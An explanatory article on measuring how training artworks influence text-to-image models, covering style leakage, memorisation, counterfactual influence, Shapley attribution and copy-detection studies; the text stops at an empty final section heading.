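# Measuring how training artworks influence the output of generative models: copying, style leakage and general capability

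## What style leakage is, and how it differs from copying and general skill

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers build one by training a neural network on an enormous collection of captioned images, including artworks, and some of its pictures look like the work of particular artists, often because the user asked for that. Style leakage occurs when the recognisable style of particular training works appears in a picture because the model trained on those works, even though the prompt didn't request that style. *The Silent Brush*, a study that ranks styles by how readily they reappear when prompts don't mention style, uses the term in nearly this way.

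### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most research on the question concerns diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. They are trained on pairs of images and texts. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of the LAION datasets, which pair texts with links to images elsewhere on the web.

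For one step of training, the software takes a picture, mixes random noise into it, and passes the mixture and the caption to the network, which has to estimate the noise. In symbols, the mixture is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the training picture, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number between 1 and 0 that fixes how much of the picture survives at noise level $t$. Training lowers the average of $\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2$, the squared gap between the true noise and the network's estimate of it, given the caption $c$. The $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the great mass of numbers that determine what it computes. They start out random, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains, and training adjusts them a little at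 a time in whatever direction improves performance.

An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture, because the equation rearranges to

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

When the noise is light, the model's estimate recovers the picture almost exactly. When the noise is heavy, the model has only the caption and faint traces of the picture to work from, and the estimate with the smallest average error is a blurry average of the training pictures that would fit them. Training therefore stores in the weights both what villages and night skies tend to look like and how people tend to paint them.

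To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the software removes some of it, and these steps repeat from ten to a thousand or more times until a clean image remains. The subject and layout settle early, and *Only-Style* (Aravanis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2025) uses this to catch faults before the picture is complete. The prompt steers the process through cross-attention, in which the network compares each patch of the unfinished picture with each word of the prompt. The words that match a patch best influence it most.

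A generative model does not use the training pictures directly when it produces an image, so a painting can influence the output only through the model's weights. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) describes a causal chain in which a source, such as an artist, produces training data, the data shape the weights, and the weights and random noise together produce the output. Because the prompt and starting noise are inputs, an experimenter can hold both fixed, substitute a model with a different training set, and see whether the picture changes.

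### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Comparing two pictures pixel by pixel is a poor way to measure how similar they look, because shifting a photograph slightly to the left changes many of its pixels, though a viewer would hardly notice. Researchers therefore use a separate neural network to turn each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. CLIP, a widely used network of this kind, also produces embeddings for text, so a picture of a cat and the words "a cat" get similar embeddings.

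The usual way to compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. A score like 0.8 means little without knowing which network made the embeddings and how high two unrelated pictures would have scored.

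### A village at night

Suppose a user gives an image model only the prompt "a village at night." The picture shows roofs and a few lit windows under a sky of thick, swirling strokes, and it reminds most viewers of Vincent van Gogh. Four different things could have caused this.

The model might have memorised a particular training picture and produced a near-copy of it. A near-copy would match the original in incidental details, such as the position of a steeple or the gaps between the stars. A search of the training set should find the original, and the same composition may well reappear when the starting noise changes. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, cite a near-copy rate of around one in a million for models trained on about a billion samples. That rate is an average, though, and researchers generally think that duplicates in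 the training set encourage memorisation, so a picture as widely reproduced as *The Starry Night* is more likely than most to be copied.

Imitation on request is much more common than style leakage and easier to identify. Groothaert, in *Unpacking the US Copyright Office's Third Report on Generative AI*, asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for a view of the sea in the style of Van Gogh and got swirling skies and bold brushstrokes within seconds. The prompt for the village rules out imitation on request, at least if the model received it as typed. Some products use a language model to expand short prompts before generating the image, so anyone checking needs to see the expanded version.

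In style leakage proper, the scene is new and its composition matches no training picture, but the handling of the paint is recognisably one artist's. Two observations together would favour this reading. The same handling recurs across different starting noise and unrelated neutral prompts, more often than one would expect from night scenes by other artists. It also fades when a model that never trained on the artist's works is given the same prompts and noise.

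If a model trained without Van Gogh's paintings still produces swirling night skies, general capability is the better explanation. Many painters, illustrators and poster designers have put visible strokes in a night sky, and a model trained on all of them may have learned a skill that does not depend on any one artist's work.

The prompt is not entirely neutral. *The Starry Night* is itself a picture of a village at night, so these plain words probably overlap with many of the captions that came with it. Generative models do link subject and style. *Beyond Starry Night* (2026) tested requests for the style of the Chinese painter Qi Baishi and found that GPT-Image-2, and systems built on it, added unrequested calligraphic inscriptions in up to 53.75% of pictures. In that test, an artist's name led the models to add a motif. Asking for a motif can probably also trigger an artist's style, which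 would still be leakage, since the user asked only for the motif. "A car park at noon" would be a stricter test, because swirls in that sky would be hard to attribute to the wording.

These explanations overlap. In *SoK*, a survey of memorisation in language models, Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that nobody has drawn a clear line between memorising and generalising. On their account, repeating a fact from the training data takes no generalisation, mimicking a person's writing style takes some, and writing a new creative story takes a lot. Style's middle position is one reason arguments about it are hard to settle.

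### Resemblance and causation

To claim style leakage is to claim that the output resembles certain training works and that it would have been different had the model not trained on them. Dai and Gifford (2024) call the check for resemblance visual analysis, which means inferring a source's impact from how similar its works look to the output. They call the second check counterfactual analysis, which means working out what the model would have produced if the source had not existed.

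A generated image can resemble an artist's work without depending on it, and the reverse is also possible. In their 2026 paper, Dai and Gifford took an image from a model trained on 50,000 artworks and found that the closest training picture, pixel for pixel, was *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. When they removed all influence of Jones's work from the model and regenerated the image, it was largely unchanged. In a model trained on only 1,336 artworks, the closest match was a fifteenth-century *Man in Prayer*, perhaps by Robert Campin, and removing Campin's works produced a significantly different image. Pixel distance is a crude measure of likeness and doesn't measure style, but attributions by CLIP-type embeddings also became less reliable as training sets grew.

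A training image could influence an output without resembling it. For example, photographs of wet streets may have affected how the model renders the glow of lit windows. Training without them would then change its picture of a village, though nobody would say the picture looks like them. Dai and Gifford have some evidence that measuring similarity and measuring the effect of removal give different results in practice. They trained one model on 384 small images and 384 more models, each with one of those images left out. For each of 1,024 outputs, they listed the eight training images that looked most similar and the eight whose removal changed the output most. The two lists shared at least one image in only 283 cases, compared with about 159 expected by chance. Some of that disagreement is probably noise, because the list of most influential images always has eight entries, even when none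 of them matters much.

Researchers who study language models face the same problem. A model that correctly fills in a missing detail about a person may have memorised it or may have guessed it from other information. To tell which, Hartmann and colleagues suggest trying the same question on a model trained without that person's record.

The line between style leakage and general capability also depends partly on how large a group of works one removes from the training set. If one removes only Van Gogh's own paintings, the homages, posters and fan art remain, along with the work of painters who learned from him. The model may well still produce his swirls, which would then count as general capability. If one removes all of those works too, the swirls may vanish, which would begin to look like leakage from a school. Dai and Gifford conjecture that removing any one artist had little effect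 on their large models because the same features were scattered over many works. They also point out that, in the trivial extreme where the whole training set is treated as a single unit, every output depends on it. A claim of leakage is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the group of works.

### What counts as a style

All this depends on people agreeing about when two pictures share a style, and they agree only up to a point. *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between computer scientists and art historians, calls style "a messy concept". In art history it covers both form, such as colour, contour and texture, and content, meaning what a work represents or communicates. When six art historians on the team assigned styles to fifty works, their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and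 1 is unanimity. Their agreement with the labels on WikiArt, a widely used online collection, averaged 0.55 on a similar scale. The styles were similar, which makes the task harder than telling Cubism from Rococo, but an auditor trying to identify whose style has leaked will often have to distinguish similar styles too.

It is hard to say what the village picture borrows from Van Gogh. It might be the blues and yellows, the thick strokes, the low horizon under a huge sky, or just the subject. The source might also be broader than Van Gogh, such as Post-Impressionism or late nineteenth-century painting in general. *MegaStyle++* (2026) argues that the usual labels, which name a genre, an artist or a medium, are too coarse, because pictures under the same label still differ a good deal. It describes a style by an overall identity plus five attributes: colour, lighting, texture, medium and brushwork.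 This leaves out composition and subject, which an art historian might well want to include.

Machine representations of style often differ from established historical categories, as *Artistic Style and the Play of Neural Style Representations* by Dangeti, Gajula and colleagues reports. Limpijankit and colleagues found that a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, tied trees and forests to Romanticism much more strongly than art historians did, because it relied on what the pictures showed. *The Art That Poses Back* (2026) used five networks to compare AI pastiches with the contemporary artworks behind them, and the average distance ranged from 0.063 to 0.674 depending on the network. Different networks put distances on different scales, so the paper is too quick to treat this elevenfold spread as a measure of how many-sided style is. Still, as the paper points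 out, two pictures can match in texture and differ in composition, so anyone who reports a style score should say which aspect it measures.

The law mostly avoids the problem by protecting works and not styles. Copyright covers the expression in a work but not the ideas or methods behind it, a distinction that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology finds in copyright laws around the world. In its example of a cartoon mouse drawing, the ears, tail and whiskers are generic, but their particular shapes and arrangement are the artist's expression. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* states that copyright does not protect style as a separate element of a work, and that in most cases an artist's style is hard to define apart from a particular work. An output can still infringe if it reproduces protectible elements of a specific picture. The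 office also cites a dissenting view from the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel, who argues that some of what people call style is sometimes copyrightable. Similarity of style can also matter indirectly. According to Mondaq's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position on Use of Works for AI Training*, the office's 2025 volume accepts that stylistically similar outputs may harm the market for the training works, though its view does not bind the courts. Proving style leakage would therefore not be enough to prove infringement.

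### Other meanings of "leakage"

"Leakage" has at least three other meanings in neighbouring research. In work on style transfer, where the user supplies a reference picture and wants only its style, "content leakage" means that the picture's subject also appears in the output, which is the reverse of style leakage. In an example from Aravanis and colleagues, the reference is a vintage poster of a car, and parts of it appear in pictures of other things. *SafeStyle* (2026) tests for this by comparing the output's embedding with the embeddings of two texts, one naming the reference's subject and one naming the subject the user requested. The output counts as leaked if it is closer to the first. *DeLeaker* (Ventura, Toker and colleagues, 2026) uses "semantic leakage" for the unintended transfer of features between separate things in one image. For example, a prompt for a zebra and a horse might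 give the horse stripes. In privacy research, leakage means disclosure, as when a language model outputs a social security number from its training data.

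## Defining influence by what changes when works are removed

Researchers define the influence of a set of works as the difference between a model trained with them and one trained without them. Saying that Van Gogh's style leaked into the village picture is therefore partly a claim about a model trained on everything except his works. Researchers differ in which works they remove and which property of the models they compare, so an artwork can have a large influence under one definition and none under another.

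### Leaving one example out

The basic definition comes from research on classifiers, models that assign labels to pictures. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the influence of training example $i$ on a labelled picture $z = (x, y)$ as

$$\mathrm{infl}(i, z) = p_S(z) - p_{S \setminus i}(z)$$

Here $S$ is the training set, and $S \setminus i$ is the same set without example $i$. Each $p$ is the probability that a model trained on the set in its subscript gives picture $x$ its correct label $y$. If the probability is 0.9 with example $i$ and 0.6 without it, the influence is 0.3. When $z$ is example $i$ itself, the influence is called self-influence, which Feldman and Zhang use to measure memorisation.

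The formula needs probabilities because training is partly random. A network starts from random weights and sees its data in random order, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the usual attribution methods don't properly account for this. If an experimenter trains one model with a painting and one without it, the difference between them reflects both the painting's effect and random variation between the runs. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) judge a single pair of models too noisy to be useful in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*.

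A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices made in training. Repeating the runs with different seeds averages out the effect of those choices, but estimating the influence of each of $n$ examples to within a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $n/\sigma^2$ training runs. With 50,000 pictures and $\sigma = 0.1$, that is about five million runs.

### Averaging over random subsets

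Feldman and Zhang get around this by changing the definition slightly. They average the leave-one-out influence over many smaller training sets, each a random selection from the full one:

$$\mathrm{infl}_m(i, z) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\big[\,p_{I \cup \{i\}}(z) - p_{I}(z)\,\big]$$

The set $I$ contains $m-1$ examples drawn at random from all those other than $i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such draws. The same batch of models can be used for every example, so the number of runs no longer grows with the number of examples. For each example, some of the models trained on it and some didn't, and the estimate is the difference between the two groups' average accuracy.

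They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using 70% of the data for each model. They found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training picture substantially influenced a test picture. The pairs involved 1,462 test pictures, of which 1,298 were strongly influenced by only one training picture. In most pairs, the two pictures looked alike. So a single picture can matter a good deal, at least when it shows something rare in the training data.

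Zhang and colleagues carried the idea over to language models. Their formula for counterfactual memorisation is

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\; x \in S}\big[M(\mathcal{A}(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\; x \notin S}\big[M(\mathcal{A}(S), x)\big]$$

Now $D$ is the full training set, $S$ is a random subset of it, $\mathcal{A}(S)$ is a model trained on that subset, and $x$ is a training document. $M$ is any measure of how well a model does on the document, in their case the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it predicts correctly. Counterfactual influence is the same subtraction, with performance measured on a different item $x'$:

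$$\mathrm{infl}(x \Rightarrow x') = \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\; x \in S}\big[M(\mathcal{A}(S), x')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\; x \notin S}\big[M(\mathcal{A}(S), x')\big]$$

The subtraction separates memory from skill. A language model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" may just be using a common placeholder name, even if those exact words are in its training data. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) found that 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier tests would count as memorised are consistent with common phrasing. These percentages are rough because they come from a test that avoids retraining, and its scores had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation on 50 sequences.

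Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. Most test documents received almost no influence from any single training document. Influence was strongest between nearly identical texts. For example, a news story about a book by the former Pope Benedict had an influence of 0.12 on an almost identical story from another website. Texts built from a common template had little influence on each other even when they matched closely, because the influence was spread across many similar documents. Similarly, when hundreds of paintings share a style, each one will probably have little influence.

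The item $x'$ can also be a model's output. The formula then compares how well the retrained models predict that existing output, which differs from comparing the new outputs they generate. For the village picture, an experimenter could test how well a model trained without Van Gogh removes noise from that image, or could have the model generate the village again from the same prompt and starting noise. A model might remove noise accurately from a picture with swirls and still rarely generate swirls itself.

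### What to remove and what to measure

The formulas work for removing one painting, all of an artist's paintings or a whole school. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2024) measures the influence of each artist as a unit rather than adding up the influences of individual paintings. It cites earlier evidence that such sums differ from the effect of removing the whole group. If a model learns the same thing from two paintings, removing only one changes nothing, so their individual influences add up to zero even if removing both would change the output a lot.

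What we measure matters just as much. Pixels are a poor choice, since a model trained without Van Gogh's paintings might move the steeple but leave the brushwork unchanged. Loss, the error that training is designed to reduce, measures how well a model handles a particular picture, including its subject and layout. A style score averaged over many prompts comes closest to what people mean by leakage. It is what Lin and colleagues call a global property, a single number $F(\theta)$ that describes a model with weights $\theta$ as a whole.

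Measuring only the average effect of removing works can also miss changes. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* identifies training examples whose removal drastically changes the spread of a measurement across training runs without necessarily changing its mean. Suppose every run with an artist's works gives a style score of 0.5, while runs without them give 0.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half. The average influence is zero, even though removing the works would visibly change the pictures.

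### A definition of style leakage

These parts combine into a definition of style leakage. Let $W$ be the training works that carry a style and $Q$ a collection of prompts that do not ask for it. Write $G_\theta(q, \varepsilon)$ for the picture that a model with weights $\theta$ makes from prompt $q$ and starting noise $\varepsilon$, and $s_W$ for a score of how strongly a picture shows the style. The presence of the style in the model is the average score over prompts and noise:

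$$F_W(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; \varepsilon}\big[\,s_W(G_\theta(q, \varepsilon))\,\big]$$

Leakage is the drop in that presence when the works are missing from training:

$$L(W) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \leftarrow \mathcal{A}(D)}\big[F_W(\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \leftarrow \mathcal{A}(D \setminus W)}\big[F_W(\theta)\big]$$

Each arrow means that the weights come from training on the set in brackets, and $D \setminus W$ is the training set without the works. The subtraction comes from Feldman and Zhang and is applied here to a group of works, while the whole-model property comes from Lin and colleagues. The restriction to prompts that don't mention style matches the one in *The Silent Brush*. None of these papers contains the combination in this form.

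If Van Gogh's style has a presence score of 0.30 in the full model and 0.25 in a model without his paintings, the leakage is 0.05. The remaining 0.25 comes partly from general capability and partly from artists who paint like him. Some of it may also come from how the score is calculated, since any painting with visible strokes might score 0.2.

An experimenter has to use the same prompts and scoring method for both models, including the same reference pictures to define the style. Removing $W$ also makes the training set smaller, so a fair comparison would include a model trained without an equal number of unrelated works. The experimenter also has to measure near-copies separately, because a model that produced *The Starry Night* for every village prompt would get a very high style score. $L(W)$ describes a model's general tendency, so it can be large even if Van Gogh's works had no influence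 on one particular village picture.

### Two painters with the same style

Leave-one-out influence works poorly as a measure when training works are redundant. For example, if two painters, A and B, have nearly identical works, someone could train four models on the same background collection plus the works of A, B, both or neither, and measure the presence of the painters' shared style in each model's output.

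| Painters in the training set | Presence of the style |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 |
| A only | 0.8 |
| B only | 0.8 |
| Neither | 0.2 |

Removing only A from the full set leaves the style's presence at 0.8, so A's leave-one-out influence is 0. The same is true of B. Removing both painters lowers the presence to 0.2, so their joint influence is 0.6, which is most of the original 0.8.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, handles this by considering every order in which the painters could join. If A joins first, the presence rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and A gets 0.6. If A joins after B, it stays at 0.8, and A gets nothing. The average over the two orders is 0.3, and B gets 0.3 by the same argument. For $n$ contributors, the formula is

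$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1} \big(F(\theta_{T \cup \{i\}}) - F(\theta_T)\big)$$

where $N$ is the set of all contributors, $T$ runs over every group that lacks contributor $i$, $|T|$ is the size of the group, and $\theta_T$ is the model trained with that group. The bracket on the right is what $i$ adds to the group. The binomial coefficient counts the groups of that size, so each size gets the same total weight.

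Lin and colleagues favour the Shapley value because it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The credits add up to the whole effect, here 0.6. Interchangeable contributors get equal credit. A contributor who never changes the measured property gets none. If that property is the sum of two others, each contributor's credit is the sum of their credits for those two.

Painter A, deciding whether to withdraw from the training set, needs the leave-one-out value, which correctly predicts that withdrawing alone would change nothing. A court or regulator asking whether the style came from these two painters at all needs the joint value of 0.6. The Shapley value is useful for dividing a fixed sum of money between the two painters, but it doesn't predict the result of any removal, since no withdrawal in this example lowers the presence by 0.3.

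Its results also depend on who counts as a contributor. If A puts half of their paintings under a second name, and either half is enough to teach the style, three interchangeable contributors get 0.2 each. A then gets 0.4 in total and B only 0.2, though the pictures are the same.

The subset average depends on the size of the subsets. Suppose that the subsets come from a large pool of painters and the four values in the table stay the same in each. A then matters only when B is absent. With subsets of 70%, as in Feldman and Zhang's experiments, B is absent 30% of the time and A's influence is 0.18. With the quarter-sized subsets that Zhang and colleagues used, it is 0.45. At one half it is 0.3, the same as the Shapley value, and Feldman and Zhang describe the two measures as closely related at that size. They differ in larger groups. Ten interchangeable painters would have Shapley values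 of 0.06 each, but in random half-sized subsets the other nine are all absent only once in 512 draws, so the subset average is about 0.001. Reports of subset-based influence should therefore give the subset size.

Computing exact Shapley values for 258 artists would require training $2^{258}$ models. Lin and colleagues instead sampled groups of Post-Impressionist artists and sped up retraining by shrinking the model and briefly fine-tuning it on each group. They checked how well each method's scores predicted the results of models retrained on random halves of the artists. The rank correlation was 61% for their Shapley estimates and 4% for leave-one-out, give or take 8 points.

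That comparison somewhat favours Shapley, because leave-one-out isn't meant to predict the effect of removing half the artists. The experiment also did not measure leakage, since it used an aesthetic score and the prompt "a Post-Impressionist painting". Removing the 40% of artists with the highest Shapley values lowered the score by only 1.86%.

Redundancy also complicates rules about credit. In *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression*, Livni, Moran and colleagues (2024) study algorithms that produce an output and a list of credited works. Their basic definition requires that removing an uncredited work from the training data make almost no difference to the output or the list. If works A and B are redundant, an algorithm could satisfy this by crediting only B when both are present and crediting A when B is missing. It couldn't leave both uncredited, because removing one would then add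 the other to the list. The definition also allows each uncredited work a small effect, and across hundreds of works these effects could add up to a style. Livni and colleagues point to a stricter property, that no group of uncredited works has any influence, and this property would matter most for leakage.

### Looking at the whole distribution of influence

Near-duplicates distort self-influence in the same way. Among about 38,000 news documents that had near-duplicates in the training set, Zhang and colleagues found that documents with more near-duplicates tended to have lower counterfactual memorisation (a correlation of −0.39). When one copy is left out of training, the others usually remain, so the model still does well on the text.

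Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, propose measuring how every training item influences a target, not only how the target influences itself. They combined 1,000 unique question-and-answer records with 100 others that each appeared in five versions, the original and four copies with one token of the answer changed. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a small language model, each on a random half of the resulting 1,500 records, and measured how much including each record in training reduced the loss on every other record.

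Records with near-duplicates were easier to extract than unique records, even though they look much less memorised when judged by self-influence. Their self-influence averaged 0.495, against 1.410 for unique records. When the researchers gave the models the questions, the answers for duplicated records scored about five times as high on BLEU, a measure of text overlap with the originals, averaging 0.363 compared with 0.070.

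In the full distribution of influences on a unique record, the largest was on average nine times the second largest. For a record with near-duplicates the ratio was only 1.3, because the copies had nearly as much influence as the record itself. The same ratio also revealed near-duplicates in CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. One picture had a self-influence of 0.6680, and another that looked almost the same had an influence of 0.6681 on it.

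For painters A and B, half-sized subsets would give each an influence of 0.3 on the shared style, and an auditor could infer from the tie that they are redundant. Strict leave-one-out would give both painters zero, so the auditor would see no sign of the redundancy. But the subset method still measures one item at a time. If a style came from a school of fifty painters, each painter's measured influence would be close to zero, and the auditor would have to remove the school as a group to see its effect.

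### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use the comparison for a different purpose. They want a guarantee that a model will hardly ever copy a protected work, even if it trained on it. For each work $C$, they choose a "safe" model that never saw $C$. A model $p$ is $k$-near access-free, in the strictest version, if for every work $C$, prompt $x$ and output $y$

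$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k} \cdot \mathrm{safe}_C(y \mid x)$$

$k$ is measured in bits, so with $k = 3$, no output can be more than eight times as likely as it is under the safe model. If a safe model trained without a poem has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing it, the real model's chance is at most eight in a billion.

A leave-one-out model could serve as the safe model, but this would require training one for every protected work. Vyas and colleagues suggest splitting the training data in two and training a model on each half, $q_1$ and $q_2$. If each work appears only once in the data, one of the two models was trained without it. They then build a combined model whose probability for each output is proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. Suppose $q_1$ reproduces a memorised picture half the time and $q_2$ never does. The smaller probability is zero, so the combined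 model never produces that picture, but it can still produce outputs that are likely under both models.

The outputs that survive include widely shared styles. If Van Gogh's paintings are in both halves, both models can learn his swirls. Vyas and colleagues accept this and define $C$ as a single piece, not an artist's collected works, because copyright doesn't protect style. In the two-painter example, a model without one of A's paintings would be almost the same as the full model, so $k$ could be close to zero while the style's presence stayed at 0.8.

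Defining $C$ as everything by A and B would give a weak guarantee. The guarantee works for copies because the safe model almost never produces one by chance, but styles are common. If the safe model produces the style in 20% of its pictures, $k = 2$ lets the real model produce it in up to 80%.

There are serious objections even to the original purpose. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that near access-free models can enable verbatim copying. In one construction, the trained model stores every work under a description of its unprotected ideas and returns the work when a prompt matches that description. One half-model returns the work with certainty, while the other, which has never seen it, gives every output some tiny probability. The smaller of the two probabilities is zero for everything except the stored work, so rescaling the total to 1 makes the combined model return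 that work every time. The guarantee technically holds, but only because $k$ varies with the prompt and is too large here to rule anything out.

Fixing $k$ for all prompts doesn't solve the problem either. Each answer can reveal up to $k$ bits about the training data, and a user who keeps asking can reconstruct all of it. Cohen built these worst cases to test the definition, and he grants that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings.

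*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that the test is both too strict and too lenient for copyright. It is too strict because the law lets later artists use the ideas in a protected work, and sometimes its expression, as in a parody. It is too lenient because a "safe" model that wasn't trained on a painting may have been trained on a dozen derivatives that contain its protected expression. Cohen also reports an objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that someone who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

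Vyas and colleagues suggest removing duplicates, or grouping works by content or author so that related ones are removed together. Cohen agrees with critics that cleaning enough data this way to train a large general-purpose model is unrealistic. His alternative, clean-room copyright protection, compares the real model with one trained without the protected work or anything derived from it. If a user would be very unlikely to copy the work with that second model, the user's chance of copying it with the real one must also be small. The comparison requires knowing which works derive from which. Copyright law at least offers criteria for deciding this, but doing the same for style would require recording which painters learned from Van Gogh, and art historians would not all agree.

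## Tests for near-copies of training images

A search for near-copies needs only one model and its training images, so it takes much less compute than removing images and training extra models to measure their influence. But it detects only copying, which is one kind of influence.

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, define memorisation for lawyers. A model has memorised a work if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial part of the work. They distinguish this from regurgitation, where the model outputs such a copy whether or not the user intended it, and from extraction, where the user deliberately obtains one. Memorisation happens during training and a regurgitated copy is only evidence of it, so a search that finds no copies doesn't prove that the model stores none. They also stress that much of what a model learns is not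 memorisation, because it comes from generalising over many works. On their definition, a model that has learned Van Gogh's brushwork but can't reproduce a substantial part of any of his paintings has memorised none of them.

### Generating and matching

The best-known search is by Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, which other researchers usually cite under the name of a co-author, Nicholas Carlini. They studied Stable Diffusion, an openly released model trained on LAION pictures. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures and generated 500 images for each, 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally gives different images, so they flagged a caption when at least ten of its 500 outputs were nearly identical to each other. They then compared the flagged outputs with the training pictures, using the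 distance

$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the pixel values of the two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $d$ is how many values there are. A distance of 0.15 or less counted as a match. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG shifts it by about 0.02.

The researchers found 94 training pictures this way, or 109 including near-copies they recognised by eye. Of these, 58% were photographs of recognisable people, and most of the others were products, logos or posters. Other art and graphics made up about a tenth at most, so the study provides little evidence about paintings. The criterion is also deliberately strict. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, the model produced a clearly recognisable picture of him, but the researchers did not count it because its distance from every training picture was above 0.3.

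In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) used a looser criterion. They asked whether an output contains an object that appears identically in a training picture, and measured this with SSCD, an embedding designed to detect copies. Of 9,000 images that Stable Diffusion generated from random training captions, about 170 (1.88%) had a similarity score above 0.5 with at least one training picture. They searched only 12 million pictures, less than 0.6% of the training data, so they must have missed some copies. One output reproduced *The Scream*, which was in the training data but not in the part they searched.

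Captions from the training set may provoke more copying than ordinary use. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), the same group used the later Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 100,000 images from real users' prompts, then searched about 400 million training pictures for matches. About 1.2% of the outputs scored above 0.5, including some false alarms caused by simple textures. Another of these outputs showed a flower made of fire. Its prompt named the artist Artgerm, and it matched a picture of orchids whose caption credits Jessica Jenney.

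These rates can't be compared with each other or with the one-in-a-million rate that Dai and Gifford cite. The 94 are distinct training pictures, while the 1.2% is a share of outputs, and one memorised picture can account for many outputs.

### Why some pictures come out as copies

Duplication in the training data is the most obvious cause of copying. Most of the pictures that Nasr and colleagues extracted appeared at least 100 times in the training data, though they had deliberately searched among duplicates. Somepalli and colleagues (2022) found that the training pictures that outputs matched closely had 34.1 copies on average, compared with 11.6 for a random training picture. In a controlled experiment in *From Modes to Memories* (2026), a small model trained on data with duplicated images produced copies in 16,605 of 50,000 samples.

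Models can copy training images even without duplicates in the training set. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, trained small models on subsets of CIFAR-10 and drew 500 samples from each model. The number of copies fell from 483 with 100 training images to 103 with 500, 2 with 1,000, and zero with 5,000.

Captions also affect copying. In their 2023 experiments, Somepalli and colleagues repeated training pictures either with the same caption each time or with a different one. Copying increased with the number of repeats when the captions were the same and decreased when they varied. They compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one picture from the model's memory. Copying of famous paintings is therefore hard to predict, because their captions vary but often have words in common. *The Starry Night*, for example, appears online as a museum photograph, a poster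 and a mug, under many different captions, but most of them probably include the title.

In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion models memorise typical examples before unusual ones, whereas Feldman and Zhang found that classifiers memorise rare examples. They trained diffusion models on 20,000 strings from an artificial grammar that allows more than six billion. No string appeared twice, but the grammar used some rules much more often than others, so some strings were more typical. As training went on, the models began to reproduce typical strings before unusual ones. The same happened with 10,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, where typical meant having a common combination of labels such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick".

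A conventional painting of a harbour at sunset may therefore be more at risk than an unusual painting, even if each appears only once in the training data. But the finding concerns which pictures a model memorises first, and unusual pictures can still be memorised. Nasr and colleagues extracted three of the 500 most unusual training pictures from Google's Imagen, all unique in its training data. They tried 10,000 on Stable Diffusion and extracted none.

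Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also used the grammar to detect partial memorisation. The models reproduced pieces of training strings more often than chance would explain before they copied any whole string. The face models likewise went through a phase of overproducing common features before they began copying. If large art models behave the same way, they could repeat fragments of training pictures and still pass every test for whole copies.

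### Newer models and searches without prompts

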